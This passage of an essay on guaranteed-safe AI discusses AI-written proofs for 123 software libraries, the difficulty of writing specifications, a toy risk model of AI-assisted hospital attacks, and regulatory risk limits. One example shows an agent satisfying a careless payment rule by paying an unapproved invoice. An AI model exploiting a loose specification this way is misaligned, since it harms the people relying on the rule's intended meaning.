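That concession makes the proposal more believable, but it also supports critics' complaint that advocates cite the danger of general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, then cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are possible. Defenders answer that many narrow applications, all built by the same process, could together meet a wide range of needs. Perhaps they could, but people would still be using chatbots, which are general-purpose systems.

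A system's guarantee applies to a model of the world, and monitoring the system after release checks whether the world still resembles that model, as it did for cars that follow RSS. Critics have also said that a good guarantee would make this monitoring pointless, but I don't think that objection works.

The last point in dispute, on which there is now good evidence, is whether AI will make formal methods fast enough to matter. According to the critique, AI would help only once it was too late. Defenders expected AI systems to prove theorems and write verified software within a few years.

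### Proofs for 123 libraries

Software companies have long used fuzzing, running a program on enormous numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more small test programs, called entry points, that feed it inputs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, turned such tests into proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Experts used to need years for this kind of work.

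The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show for each one that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). This holds for every input under 64 megabytes, in a model of the RISC-V processor design and the Linux operating system.

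A guarantee that covers every input is much stronger than the evidence from fuzzing. If 100 million random inputs cause no crash, the formula for failure-free samples gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 33 million inputs drawn in the same way would cause one. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that causes a crash.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. No one could read that many lines, but no one has to, because a comparatively small program checks each step. ARIA relies on the same fact in its call for proposals when it writes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*).

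The proofs still depend on the model of the processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so it does not assume a bug-free compiler. It covers only one program so far, but the restriction to RISC-V does not look permanent.

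Faults can also lie in what a proof assumes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a programmer's fuzzing of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been proved correct in the proof language Lean. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the fuzzing found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in the Lean runtime, the software that runs beneath every compiled Lean program. This is a good result for formal methods and also a reason to keep testing verified software.

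The defenders were right about the speed of AI for software, but the result supports their claims about the physical world much less. A model of a processor can be nearly perfect because the processor follows a published manual, and no such manual exists for a virus or a financial market.

### When the specification is the hard part

"The program does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it means the same thing for every program and can be stated without knowing what the program is for. But a payment library that sends money to the wrong account and then exits normally would still satisfy it.

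Someone has to write down what each program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing these requirements and choosing the model and assumptions are now the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, a developer at Anthropic asked Claude to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. They welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way does not establish that the code is correct. Their firm sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the part that AI does not yet do well, but other evidence supports their argument.

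*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found that language models translating plain language into formal rules usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. For example, a careless translation of "do not pay an invoice without approval" is "every payment comes after an approval", which an agent can satisfy by paying invoice B after somebody approved invoice A. The correct version must tie the payment and the approval to the same invoice. A verifier can still prove that an agent follows the careless version, and the certificate will look as convincing as one for the correct version.

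Proof checking only partly removes the need to trust an AI system. A proof checker can catch a mistake in a proof, whoever wrote it, but not a mistake in the specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. If an AI system writes both, a person has to check the specification.

Faster proofs still shorten a project, but only down to the time needed to write the specification and the model. Suppose that writing takes two months and the proof takes ten. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.1 months instead of twelve, and any further speedup of the proof saves at most three days.

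Reducing the time a proof takes from ten months to a few days also lets engineers try more than one specification. They can write a draft, look at what follows from it and correct it. For example, they can ask whether the draft allows an agent to pay an unapproved invoice, and the tool will find the example with A and B. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI suggest using AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a specification in this way. This works when people recognise a bad consequence as soon as they see one, as most people can with invoices. It is harder for a specification such as "the AI system does not manipulate its users", because two reasonable people may disagree about whether the same conversation was manipulative.

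### Breaking a harm into steps

When nobody can write a world model that supports a proof, analysts can still estimate a risk by breaking the harm into steps. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard tool for this called a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

Numerical risk models for general-purpose AI apply the same idea to misuse. The toy model below uses invented numbers to describe criminals who attack hospitals in one region, with and without the help of an AI model.

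| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 50 | 100 |
| Probability of getting into a network | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of staying undetected | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of then shutting down the hospital's systems | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 1.5 | 7.2 |

The last row is the product of the others. AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by 4.8, and nearly all of the increase comes from the first two steps.

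In this example, the best single safeguard targets a step that AI did not affect. If the hospitals install better monitoring, and the probability of staying undetected drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the number of attacks falls to 2.4. The two safeguards aimed at steps that AI did affect achieve less. If the developer trains the model to refuse to help with break-ins, and this lowers the probability of getting in from 0.4 to 0.25, the number falls to 4.5. If the developer checks customers' identities and deters a fifth of the groups, it falls to 5.8. Because the steps are multiplied together, a safeguard's effect depends on the proportion by which it lowers a step, regardless of how much AI raised that step.

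If refusals and monitoring work independently, together they would bring the number back to 1.5, the level without AI. But the groups that get in despite the refusals are probably more skilled, and they may also be better at hiding. If their probability of staying undetected is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the number is 3.0.

Such models usually rely on experts for their numbers, because there are few records of attacks that were previously impossible. How the analyst combines the experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose a different harm requires four steps, and three experts estimate the probability of each step. The first expert says 0.01 for every step, the second 0.1 and the third 0.4.

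| Method | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| Take the middle estimate for each step | 0.0001 |
| Average the estimates for each step, then multiply | 0.0008 |
| Multiply each expert's estimates, then average the results | 0.0086 |
| Use the most pessimistic expert | 0.0256 |

The second and third rows use the same twelve numbers and the same kind of average, yet one result is ten times the other. The second row averages step by step, which mixes the experts' views, as if the pessimist could be right about one step and the optimist about the next. If their disagreement is about one thing, such as how capable the AI model is, then whoever is right about the first step is probably right about all of them, and the third row is the better choice.

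With a limit of 0.01, the AI model passes under the first three methods and fails under the fourth. The experts disagree, as the two models of the electricity grid did, but it may take years to find out which expert is right. An analyst should at least choose the method before seeing the estimates, and publish each expert's result as well as the combined figure.

### Limits for a model with many uses

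A developer who has such an estimate needs a limit to compare it with, and there is no agreed limit for general-purpose AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British regulation. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, and the third is independent verification of safety claims.

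The committee also notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes and that its full potential is still unclear. This makes the risks difficult to add up. If a regulator lists ten kinds of harm and permits a probability of 0.01 for each, the total probability may be as high as 0.1. The regulator could instead set the total first and allow each harm a tenth of it, much as the British authorities did for Concorde. But while an aeroplane's designers can list fairly completely the ways it can fail, a list of harms from a general-purpose model may omit the most important one.

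The methods that work today avoid the problem by limiting their guarantees to a short horizon. Of the approaches reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only run-time monitoring had a demonstrated record in commercial use, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. No approach was simultaneously sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with completing the task.

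The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers set their own limits on acceptable risk. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must decide how to judge whether each serious risk they identify is acceptable. They must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and allow a safety margin. They may also define the tiers partly by an estimate of the risk itself, but this is optional.

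Capabilities are easier to measure than harms, just as a lost radio link is easier to measure than a crash. But to choose a tier based on risk, a developer needs something like the hospital model. Suppose society accepts three successful attacks a year. With 100 groups, and the other steps as in the table, the number of successful attacks is 18 times the probability of getting in, so that probability can be at most 0.17. With the AI model in the example, the probability is 0.4, so the model fails. In a region where all the hospitals have the better monitoring, the limit is 0.5, and the same model passes. A tier based only on the model's capabilities would be the same in both regions, and a developer who releases the model everywhere at once would have to set the tier for the region with the weaker defences.
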